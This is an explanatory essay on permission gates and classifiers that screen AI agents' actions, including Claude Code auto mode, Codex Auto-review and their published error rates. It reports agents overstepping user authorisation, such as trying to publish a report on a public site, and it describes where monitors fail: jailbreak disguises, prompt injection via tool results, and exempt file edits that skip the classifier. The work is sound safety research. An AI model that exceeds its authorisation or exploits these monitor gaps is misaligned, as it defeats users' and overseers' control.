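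Designers also have to choose what to withhold from the judge. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gets the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full proposed tool call and notes on the tool's effects. It doesn't get the agent's reasoning, which probably makes it harder for a mistaken agent to persuade the judge. If the judge crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid answer, the gate blocks the action.

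Developers must also choose which model acts as judge. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.classifier*, a ready-made judge in a toolkit for building agents, uses the agent's own model unless the developer picks another, so agent and judge may share blind spots. A separate check by the same model can still help. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in situations where they were likely to do something risky. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 18.3% of cases, and in 55.2% when told to be careful. With a separate check by the same model, which worked from a short general description of what the agent was doing, the figure was 79.6%.

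### Turning written rules into training data

Teams can combine written criteria with fine-tuning by having a language model turn the criteria into labelled examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They began with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to refuse. For chemical weapons, the allowed kinds included explanations of high-school chemistry, and the refused kinds included content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

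A language model without the usual safety training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and paraphrased them, or disguised them with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). They used this material to fine-tune one classifier to check users' messages and another to check Claude's answers as it wrote them.

The researchers designed the first version of the classifiers to favor security over convenience, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For the second, they greatly expanded the list of harmless topics and adjusted the thresholds. This version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Sharma and colleagues also tried three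 LLM judges based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which received 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the judges, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less.

The weakness that prompted the 2026 successor supports the argument about context. Attackers had persuaded a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and a classifier that received only the answer could miss the meaning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. In the final version, a linear probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned model.

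| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then fine-tuned model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The weakness counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference between systems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured only 0.073% for the earlier design, so most of that drop doesn't come from the new design.

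All of these classifiers screen text, and one constitution can serve every user because instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are off limits no matter who asks. But whether an agent may delete a branch depends on what the user said. Training data for a classifier that screens actions therefore has to vary the request as well as the action, with the same deletion labelled safe after one request and dangerous after another.

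### Too few dangerous examples

Critics of trained classifiers point out that a team rarely has enough dangerous actions to train even a model with only five weights. Zheng and colleagues agree that real unsafe actions are too rare, so they created artificial examples.

This is a strong objection to fitting a small model from scratch. It is weaker against a fine-tuned guard, which builds on a language model's existing training, and an LLM judge needs no labelled actions before a team can start using it. This weakens the case that hand-coded scores are the only option on the first day.

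Every gate, whether a points table or a trained classifier, still needs dangerous examples for testing. To be 95% confident that a gate's false negative rate is below 5%, a team needs to test it on 59 dangerous actions, even if the gate catches them all. At a base rate of 0.5%, the team would have to label about 12,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many. A team that avoids training a model for lack of labels will therefore still need them later to measure how well its points table works.

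People may also disagree about the labels. In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 users, six thought the system didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more requests for approval than were strictly necessary. A classifier trained on the six users' labels would annoy or alarm the two who wanted more requests.

### Are synthetic examples realistic enough?

Generated examples solve the shortage only if they resemble what agents really do. Zheng and colleagues warn that their data may have gaps, and may contain the biases and labelling errors of the language model that helped make it. The risk is greatest for dangers that the model generates no examples of, such as an agent posting a confidential script on a public site to get help with debugging. Such cases will be missing from both the training data and any test set that the same model generates, so the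 guard's score won't reveal the gap.

False alarms are easier to measure than missed dangerous actions. Safe actions are plentiful in any real log, so a team can run a new guard on a week of ordinary work, count the false alarms and adjust. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they set their thresholds partly on a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A team can't count missed dangerous actions this way, because a week of ordinary work may contain none. A guard trained on synthetic data can therefore have a well-established false positive rate and a false negative rate that is mostly guesswork. Testing on past incidents helps, and so does paying people to attack the system, as Anthropic did for both versions of its classifiers.

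### Written criteria are not code

A program applies its rules exactly as written, but an LLM judge receives its policy as text and isn't guaranteed to apply every sentence. Tang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in models from 2023 to early 2025. Given a general description of a risky action, the models labelled it risky more than 98% of the time. Given the full record of an agent taking the same action, they identified the risk in 78.2% of cases on average. More capable models did slightly better, but the trend was weak, and current models may differ. All 328 test cases were risky, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often these models raise false alarms.

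Long policies make the judge's task harder. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes what the company calls a challenging test, in which the model receives several policies at once and must classify each text correctly under all of them.

Policies can also contradict themselves. The instructions for Magentic-UI's judge require approval for code that "creates files that were not approved", but a few lines later they list creating files among the things that don't need approval. If an agent writes code that creates a file nobody mentioned, both examples apply. A programmer who wrote two such rules would have to choose which one takes priority, or the order of the code would determine it. A judge returns a verdict despite the contradiction, so the team may not notice it until two similar actions get different verdicts.

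Supporters of LLM judges can reply that some policies, such as the earlier ban on sharing anything the user would consider confidential, can't be written as code. A judge that enforces such a policy most of the time protects more than a search for the word "confidential". This argument doesn't apply to "never delete the production database", which can be written as code, so a team has little reason to leave it to a judge.

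## The case for using both in layers

People who favour layered gates want both the guarantees of fixed rules and the judgement of a classifier, so they let rules settle the clear cases and send the rest to the classifier. For example, the rules can allow an agent to read a source file without further checks and forbid it to switch off the company's security logs. Deleting a branch falls in between, so that decision goes to the classifier.

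Layering also saves time and money, because most of an agent's steps are too harmless to need an LLM judge.

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of such a gate. Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview on one paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by late 2026 it had become the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. *Auto Mode*, a documentation page for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a similar design, with fixed rules followed by a two-stage classifier.

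### The order of checks in auto mode

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It compares the action with deny and ask rules that the user or their organisation wrote. A deny rule blocks the action, and an ask rule shows it to a person.
2. It allows the action if the tool can't change anything, as with reading a file or searching text. It also allows actions that match a narrow rule the user wrote in advance, such as permission to run the project's tests.
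3. It allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder.
4. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

A few actions, such as a command to delete the whole disk, skip the classifier by default because separate fixed checks handle them.

The third step exists because a coding agent edits files constantly, and a classifier call for each edit would slow it down. Anthropic argues that version control, which records changes to the code, lets users review these edits later.

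The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and works in two stages. Stage one gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, stage two receives the same material, reasons step by step and can reverse the decision.

The instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by what it does, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands, they count as one action. The instructions also set a high standard for permission, so a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't authorised a repair.

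When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in a person, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. It also denies an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

The last layer is therefore the same permission prompt that auto mode was meant to replace. People may read a prompt more carefully after several blocked actions than after dozens of routine requests, but that is a guess.

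When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the second agent's instructions look like a user's request, so everything in them seems authorised. The classifier checks these instructions before the handover, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. It also checks the second agent's actions at the end, but then it only adds a warning to the results.

### Prohibitions in code and in prose

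A deny rule is one of auto mode's two kinds of absolute prohibition. It is a pattern that Claude Code matches before the classifier runs, and it applies even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so nothing in the agent's instructions can change them.

A hard denial is a sentence in the classifier's instructions. The default one covers data exfiltration (sending code or secrets to an outside destination). The classifier should refuse such an action even if the user asked for it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A hard denial rules out exceptions, but it doesn't help the classifier recognise a leak in the first place. In a March 2026 test, the classifier missed 5.7% of artificial leaks.

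Auto mode also has soft denials, which cover actions such as force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of a project's code). A written exception can override a soft denial, and so can a user who describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits a force push, while "clean up the repo" is too general. A developer's personal exception can override a soft denial that their organisation added. Anthropic therefore tells organisations to use deny rules for anything that must never run.

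Deny rules match patterns, so they can miss variants of the commands they are meant to block. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match a push with an extra option between those two words. A company can reduce this risk by pairing the rule, which reliably stops the usual form of the command, with a classifier that has a good chance of stopping the others.

### What the classifier reads

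The classifier works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return.

Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't mislead the classifier, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Tool results are the main route for prompt injection, so leaving them out keeps an instruction hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. The classifier can often judge an action without them. For example, if a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the request because the user never asked for it. A separate detector scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

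Anthropic tried two alternatives to showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When it added the agent's explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of dangerous actions. When it showed only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design gives great weight to what the user writes. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, tested auto mode by instructing an agent to make particular tool calls. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Anthropic mostly intends this, because an explicit request is supposed to count as permission. But it gives little protection to a user who asks for the wrong thing or pastes in instructions without reading them closely.

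The classifier also lacks facts that the agent has. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's owner or guessed. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts directly, such as a list of the changes at risk before a command that could erase unsaved work.

### What the second stage gains and loses

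In March 2026 Anthropic published results from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees; 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised; and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Safe actions in real traffic | Real overeager actions | Artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one flags | 8.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Both stages flag | 0.4% | 83% | 94.3% |
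| Share of flagged actions that stage two releases | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The first column gives false positive rates, which fall from 8.5% after stage one to 0.4% after both stages, so stage two clears about 95% of stage one's false alarms. Anthropic reports that stage one misses 6.6% of overeager actions and the two stages together miss 17%, so they catch 93.4% and 83%. Stage two therefore releases about 11% of the overeager actions that stage one caught ((93.4 − 83) / 93.4).

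Stage two is much more likely to release a safe action than a dangerous one. But it can't catch a dangerous action that stage one has already allowed, so even a perfect second stage would have left the false negative rate on these cases at 6.6%.

Whether a second check makes a gate stricter or more lenient depends on how the designer combines the two. Take two independent checks, each with an invented false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 20%:

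| The gate stops an action if | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag it | 0.04% | 36% |
| Either check flags it | 3.96% | 4% |

Auto mode uses both arrangements. The two classifier stages must agree before they block an action, while either a deny rule or the classifier can block an action on its own. Real checks are rarely independent, so these figures are extremes. Auto mode's two stages use the same transcript and nearly the same instructions, so a misleading request could easily fool both.

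The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. Sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also tuned stage one on these cases, so the 6.6% figure would probably be worse on new ones.

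In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

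### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 to measure how much harm reaches users, which error rates on single actions don't show. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

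The comparison favours auto mode, but it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. The percentages therefore don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the result across all sessions would reverse. That could happen if, for example, auto mode sessions ran longer and gave the system more to flag. Users also chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The rating model may also have made mistakes, but these could explain the gap only if they differed between the two groups.

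Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. Anthropic also describes an internal case similar to the earlier script example. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include at least one block. Anthropic presents this as a sign that auto mode is doing useful work, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 safe actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Without knowing what the classifier blocked, we can't tell how many of the blocks were useful.

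### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests covering four kinds of work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests vary in directness, in how many items they could cover and in whether those items belong to a production system.

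In one example, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The user has a job for that ticket on the cluster, but another job there has almost the same name, and the agent must leave it alone. For every request, the researchers used a fixed rule to list the items the agent was allowed to change. They counted an action as dangerous if it affected anything else.

They ran the requests in isolated containers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and recorded 253 actions that changed something.

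| Route | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Exempt file edits | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode allowed 81% of the dangerous actions. Edits to files in the project folder made up 36.8% of all actions and never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier still allowed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked almost a third of the safe ones.

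The file edits were a side effect of the test's design. The researchers replaced the real cluster and storage systems with substitutes that kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited those files directly. These edits made up 49 of the 78 dangerous actions that auto mode allowed in the storage tasks. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used the most convenient tool and wasn't trying to evade the gate.

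Auto mode was also stricter when the request involved a production system. Its false negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier apparently flagged more production commands in general and became only slightly better at identifying unauthorised ones. It seemed to miss precise commands more often than sweeping ones, though this may partly reflect the mix of tasks.

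The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode, little more than the 29.7% it completed with all permission checks off. The improvement came from the tasks that involved restarting services, where safe completion rose from 43.8% to 59.4%, while safe completion of the storage tasks fell slightly.

A language model labelled actions as dangerous or not, and a human checker agreed with its label in 44 of 50 cases. Changing all six disputed labels would lower the overall false negative rate only to 79.6%, so labelling errors of this kind can't explain the result.

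### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two tests measured different things. Anthropic's 17% is the error rate of the classifier, while the 81% also counts actions that skipped it. If e is the share of dangerous actions that are exempt, and m is the classifier's false negative rate on the rest, the rate for the whole gate is:

e + (1 − e) × m

In AmPermBench, 51 of the 142 dangerous actions (36%) were exempt from the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the rest, which puts the gate's overall miss rate at 81%. If the classifier had missed only 17%, as in Anthropic's test, the gate would still have missed 47% overall. With a perfect classifier, the gate would have missed only the 36% that were exempt.

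The exemption layer let 51 dangerous actions through, and the classifier layer let through another 64. The exemption is a hand-written rule based on a file's location and the tool editing it, not on what the file controls. That is usually reasonable for ordinary source code, but it's riskier in projects where changing a file can change a running system, which is how some teams manage their servers and data pipelines.

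The rest of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which Claude happened to go too far, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with similar names. Telling these targets apart requires knowing who owns each job or which files a request covers. The agent may have looked this up, but the classifier never receives the tool output containing the answer. Withholding tool output protects the classifier from planted instructions, but it also makes this test much harder.

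Ji and colleagues tested one model on four invented kinds of work in April 2026, and they say the 81% does not estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday use. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, partly in response to attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. But *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a newer version of auto mode in October and found that file operations already allowed in the working folder still skipped the classifier.

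A team that keeps important records in its project folder can partly close this gap with a deny or ask rule for those files. Missing information about who owns what is harder to fix, because the classifier would need a trustworthy source for it.

### Codex Auto-review and the sandbox

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing on his blog about Anthropic's figures, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But he wants more independent confirmation, and he would rather run agents where they don't have the data or tools to do harm. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies part of that idea by running in a sandbox. By default, it can edit files in certain folders and run local commands but can't access the network, and it has to ask permission for anything outside those limits.

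Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI replaced the person who answers these requests with a second agent. They give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed permission, and the reviewer approved 713 of them.
- Of the seven it denied, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

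The user was interrupted three times, compared with 720 times if every action had required manual approval. This reduction depends heavily on the sandbox, which handled almost 93% of the actions without involving the reviewer.

The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does, so it could find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it. But OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning, so the agent's explanations and any instructions planted in tool results can also reach the reviewer.

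As in auto mode, repeated denials stop the agent. The limit is three in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, within one turn (the agent's work on a single user message). A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if the policy forbids any override.

OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If all of those requests were safe, the false positive rate would be 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything, so some of the requests may have been unsafe, and denying those could be correct. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, a false negative rate of 9.7%. It caught 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving malicious code or stolen data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional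 misses were not serious.

These results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier, which missed 17% of real overeager actions, because the two companies used different cases and OpenAI's were artificial. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands without the user's consent, and the company doesn't expect systems of this kind to give firm guarantees.

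The sandbox also creates an exemption, since the reviewer never checks what happens inside it. The file edits in AmPermBench would probably have gone unreviewed in Codex too, if the records were in a folder the agent could write to. But a sandbox limits what an unreviewed action can reach. A script inside it can damage the files there, but can't send them to a public website while network access is off. Auto mode's exemption for file edits doesn't set such a limit by itself, though users can also run auto mode with a sandbox.

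Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review and its sandbox cut successful attacks by about 69%. The test shows much less about auto mode's effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without it. Most of the difference between the two products therefore came from the models' own resistance to the attacks.

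## What each kind of error costs and where to set the threshold

Auto mode's second stage clears most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and so does the right threshold for any gate that gives each action a score.

### A threshold from expected costs

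*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard method for classifiers, which is to choose the answer with the lower expected cost. An answer's expected cost is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability.

Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the gate stops the action, it makes a mistake only when the action is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the gate allows it, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping is cheaper when

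(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false negative is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is a 1/51 (about 2%) probability that the action is unsafe, so the gate should stop an action that is 97% likely to be safe. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

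With a 2% threshold, the gate would stop a push that the user had asked for, because the invented logistic regression from earlier gave it a 3% probability of danger. The gate would even stop an action with none of the five features, because the model's constant alone gives 4.7%. Either 50 to 1 is the wrong ratio for this gate, or the model can't give safe actions a low enough probability of danger, or its training data contained too many dangerous actions.

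The costs themselves are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a cost table that accompanies a well-known set of German credit data. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. The mistake is measuring the first entry against the profit the bank could have made and the second against its present position. A team designing a gate would make a similar mistake if it counted the work lost to false positives as a cost and also counted the value of the work done as a benefit of every allowed action.

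### What the score has to mean

The rule works only if p is a real probability. The branch deletion's score of 65 in the earlier points table doesn't mean it was 65% likely to be dangerous, so a 2% threshold can't be applied to those scores.

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe an alternative for scores that only rank actions correctly. The team tries each possible cut-off on a set of labelled past actions, adds up the cost of the errors and keeps the cut-off with the lowest total. This also works for a hand-coded score, but it needs labelled examples of dangerous actions, so a team that chose a points table because it had none can't set the threshold this way.

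An LLM judge that answers only "yes" or "no" has no visible threshold. Its developers can tell it to lean towards blocking, as Anthropic does in stage one, but they can't use words to set the threshold to 2%. They have to measure the judge's error rates and reword its instructions until the balance between the two kinds of error looks right.

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a gate uses a poor confidence figure as a probability. Small language models proposed calls to software tools, and each call ran only if its estimated chance of being correct exceeded a threshold. In the high-risk setting, a wrong call lost nine times as many points as a correct one gained, which gives a threshold of 90%. With the model's raw confidence as the estimate, Llama 3 8B lost an average of 0.32 points per task, whereas running no calls would have scored zero.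 With a separately trained confidence estimate, it gained an average of 0.02 points, avoiding the losses but running few calls.

The base rate must also match the one behind the probabilities. Teams often train on roughly equal numbers of safe and dangerous actions because real dangerous ones are so rare. Elkan proves how to correct for this. In terms of odds, the correction is:

real odds = classifier's odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

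Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe actions rates an action 80% likely to be dangerous, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 0.5% of real actions are dangerous, correcting for that rate multiplies the odds by 0.005/0.995, giving about 0.02, or a probability of 2%. If missing a dangerous action is 50 times as bad as stopping a safe one, the right threshold is about 80% on this classifier's own scale. A team that set it at 2% would stop nearly everything.

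The correction assumes that the dangerous training examples resemble the dangerous actions in real use, and likewise for the safe ones. Synthetic training data may not meet that condition.

### Auto mode's two stages with costs attached

Suppose 10,000 actions reach auto mode's classifier and 50 of them are dangerous, an assumed base rate of 0.5%. The table below shows the counts that follow from Anthropic's published error rates. The last two columns add up the harm from all errors, with one false positive as the unit, for two possible levels of harm from a false negative.

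| Gate | False positives | False negatives | Cost if a false negative costs 50 | Cost if a false negative costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.5 | 465 | 4,290 |
| Stage one alone | 846 | 3.3 | 1,011 | 2,496 |
| Stop everything | 9,950 | 0 | 9,950 | 9,950 |

If a false negative is 50 times as bad as a false positive, using both stages does less than half as much total harm as using stage one alone. If it is 500 times as bad, stage one alone does less harm. Stage one alone produces 806 more false positives and 5.2 fewer false negatives, so the two options do equal harm when a false negative is as bad as 806 / 5.2, or about 155, false positives. Above that ratio, it is better to leave out the second stage.

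The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed base rate. It would rise to nearly 800 if only 0.1% of actions were dangerous and fall to about 15 if 5% were. Ling and Sheng explain that base rates and costs are interchangeable here, so doubling the share of dangerous actions has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. A team arguing about whether a leak is worth 100 or 200 interruptions may do better to measure how often its agents attempt dangerous actions.

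The difference between the two false negative rates is also uncertain, because it comes from about five of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If the true gap were 5 percentage points instead of about 10, the break-even point would be above 300. Although the exact break-even point is uncertain, the second stage is probably worth using for ordinary coding work, where a typical mistake takes an hour or two to repair.

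### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Security engineers faced the same problem with intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false positive rate limits how useful such a system can be. The share of alarms that are correct follows from Bayes' theorem:

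share of alarms that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of intrusions the system detects and f is the false positive rate.

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the system detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Most people miss this because they focus on the detector's accuracy and forget how much harmless activity it examines.

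Dangerous actions are probably much more common among an agent's tool calls than intrusions were in Axelsson's logs, so the problem is milder for a gate. In the example above, about 51% of the actions that both stages stop are dangerous, compared with 5% for stage one alone. If the base rate were 0.1%, the figure for both stages would fall to 17%.

If both stages together caught every dangerous action, the share of stops that are correct would rise only from 51% to 56%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 68%. A team that wants people to take its alarms seriously should therefore usually reduce false positives first, even though the harm comes from false negatives.

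Axelsson thought operators would stop trusting a system long before it reached 50% false alarms. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, so he relied on studies of people monitoring power stations, paper mills and large ships.

### How false positives make people less careful

The threshold formula assumes that each false positive does a fixed amount of harm by interrupting someone. If each unnecessary prompt also makes people less careful with the next one, false positives eventually cause false negatives.

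In Anthropic's study of paid testers, described earlier, the testers stopped fewer of the planted dangerous commands as a session went on, while the rate for auto mode's classifier stayed flat. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. If a tester had also checked every command, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

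The setting was artificial, and the testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop over a session, because testers who click quickly probably also get through more prompts.

Outside the study, the settings people choose are more informative than their high approval rates. In June 2026, about 5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. These users responded to repeated prompts by removing much of the check.

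*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

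People do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action individually stopped about 60% of these, and an automated reviewer stopped about 54%, but the study was too small to show whether that difference is real. The participants had practised on examples first and had only 18 prompts, written in plain language.

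Results from Yan's third group suggest that fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. These participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what came up. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan compared whole designs and so can't isolate the cause.

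The threshold for review should be higher when the reviewer misses more dangerous actions. Suppose each review counts as a loss of 1, a dangerous action that runs counts as a loss of 50, and the reviewer catches a share d of the dangerous actions. Escalating an action that has probability p of being dangerous then prevents an expected loss of p × d × 50, so it's worthwhile only if p exceeds 1 / (50 × d).

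| Reviewer | Share of dangerous actions caught | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 2% |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 60% | 3.3% |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 13.6% | 15% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 40% |

The two studies used different dangerous actions, so these thresholds are only illustrations. A gate should block an action that has a 30% chance of being dangerous rather than let it run, because asking a tired person to review it gives little protection.

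### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a gate whose escalations tire the reviewer. Turan, an independent researcher, wrote 125 agent actions that are deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He weights allowing one of the 31 as 50 times worse than a false alarm. Rules and a language model give each action a risk score, and the gate escalates those above a threshold.

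Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer. Under that assumption, escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss, because the scoring model couldn't separate the hard cases well enough to justify allowing many of them.

He then assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity and after that becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th review. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that get through in this simulation.

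| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

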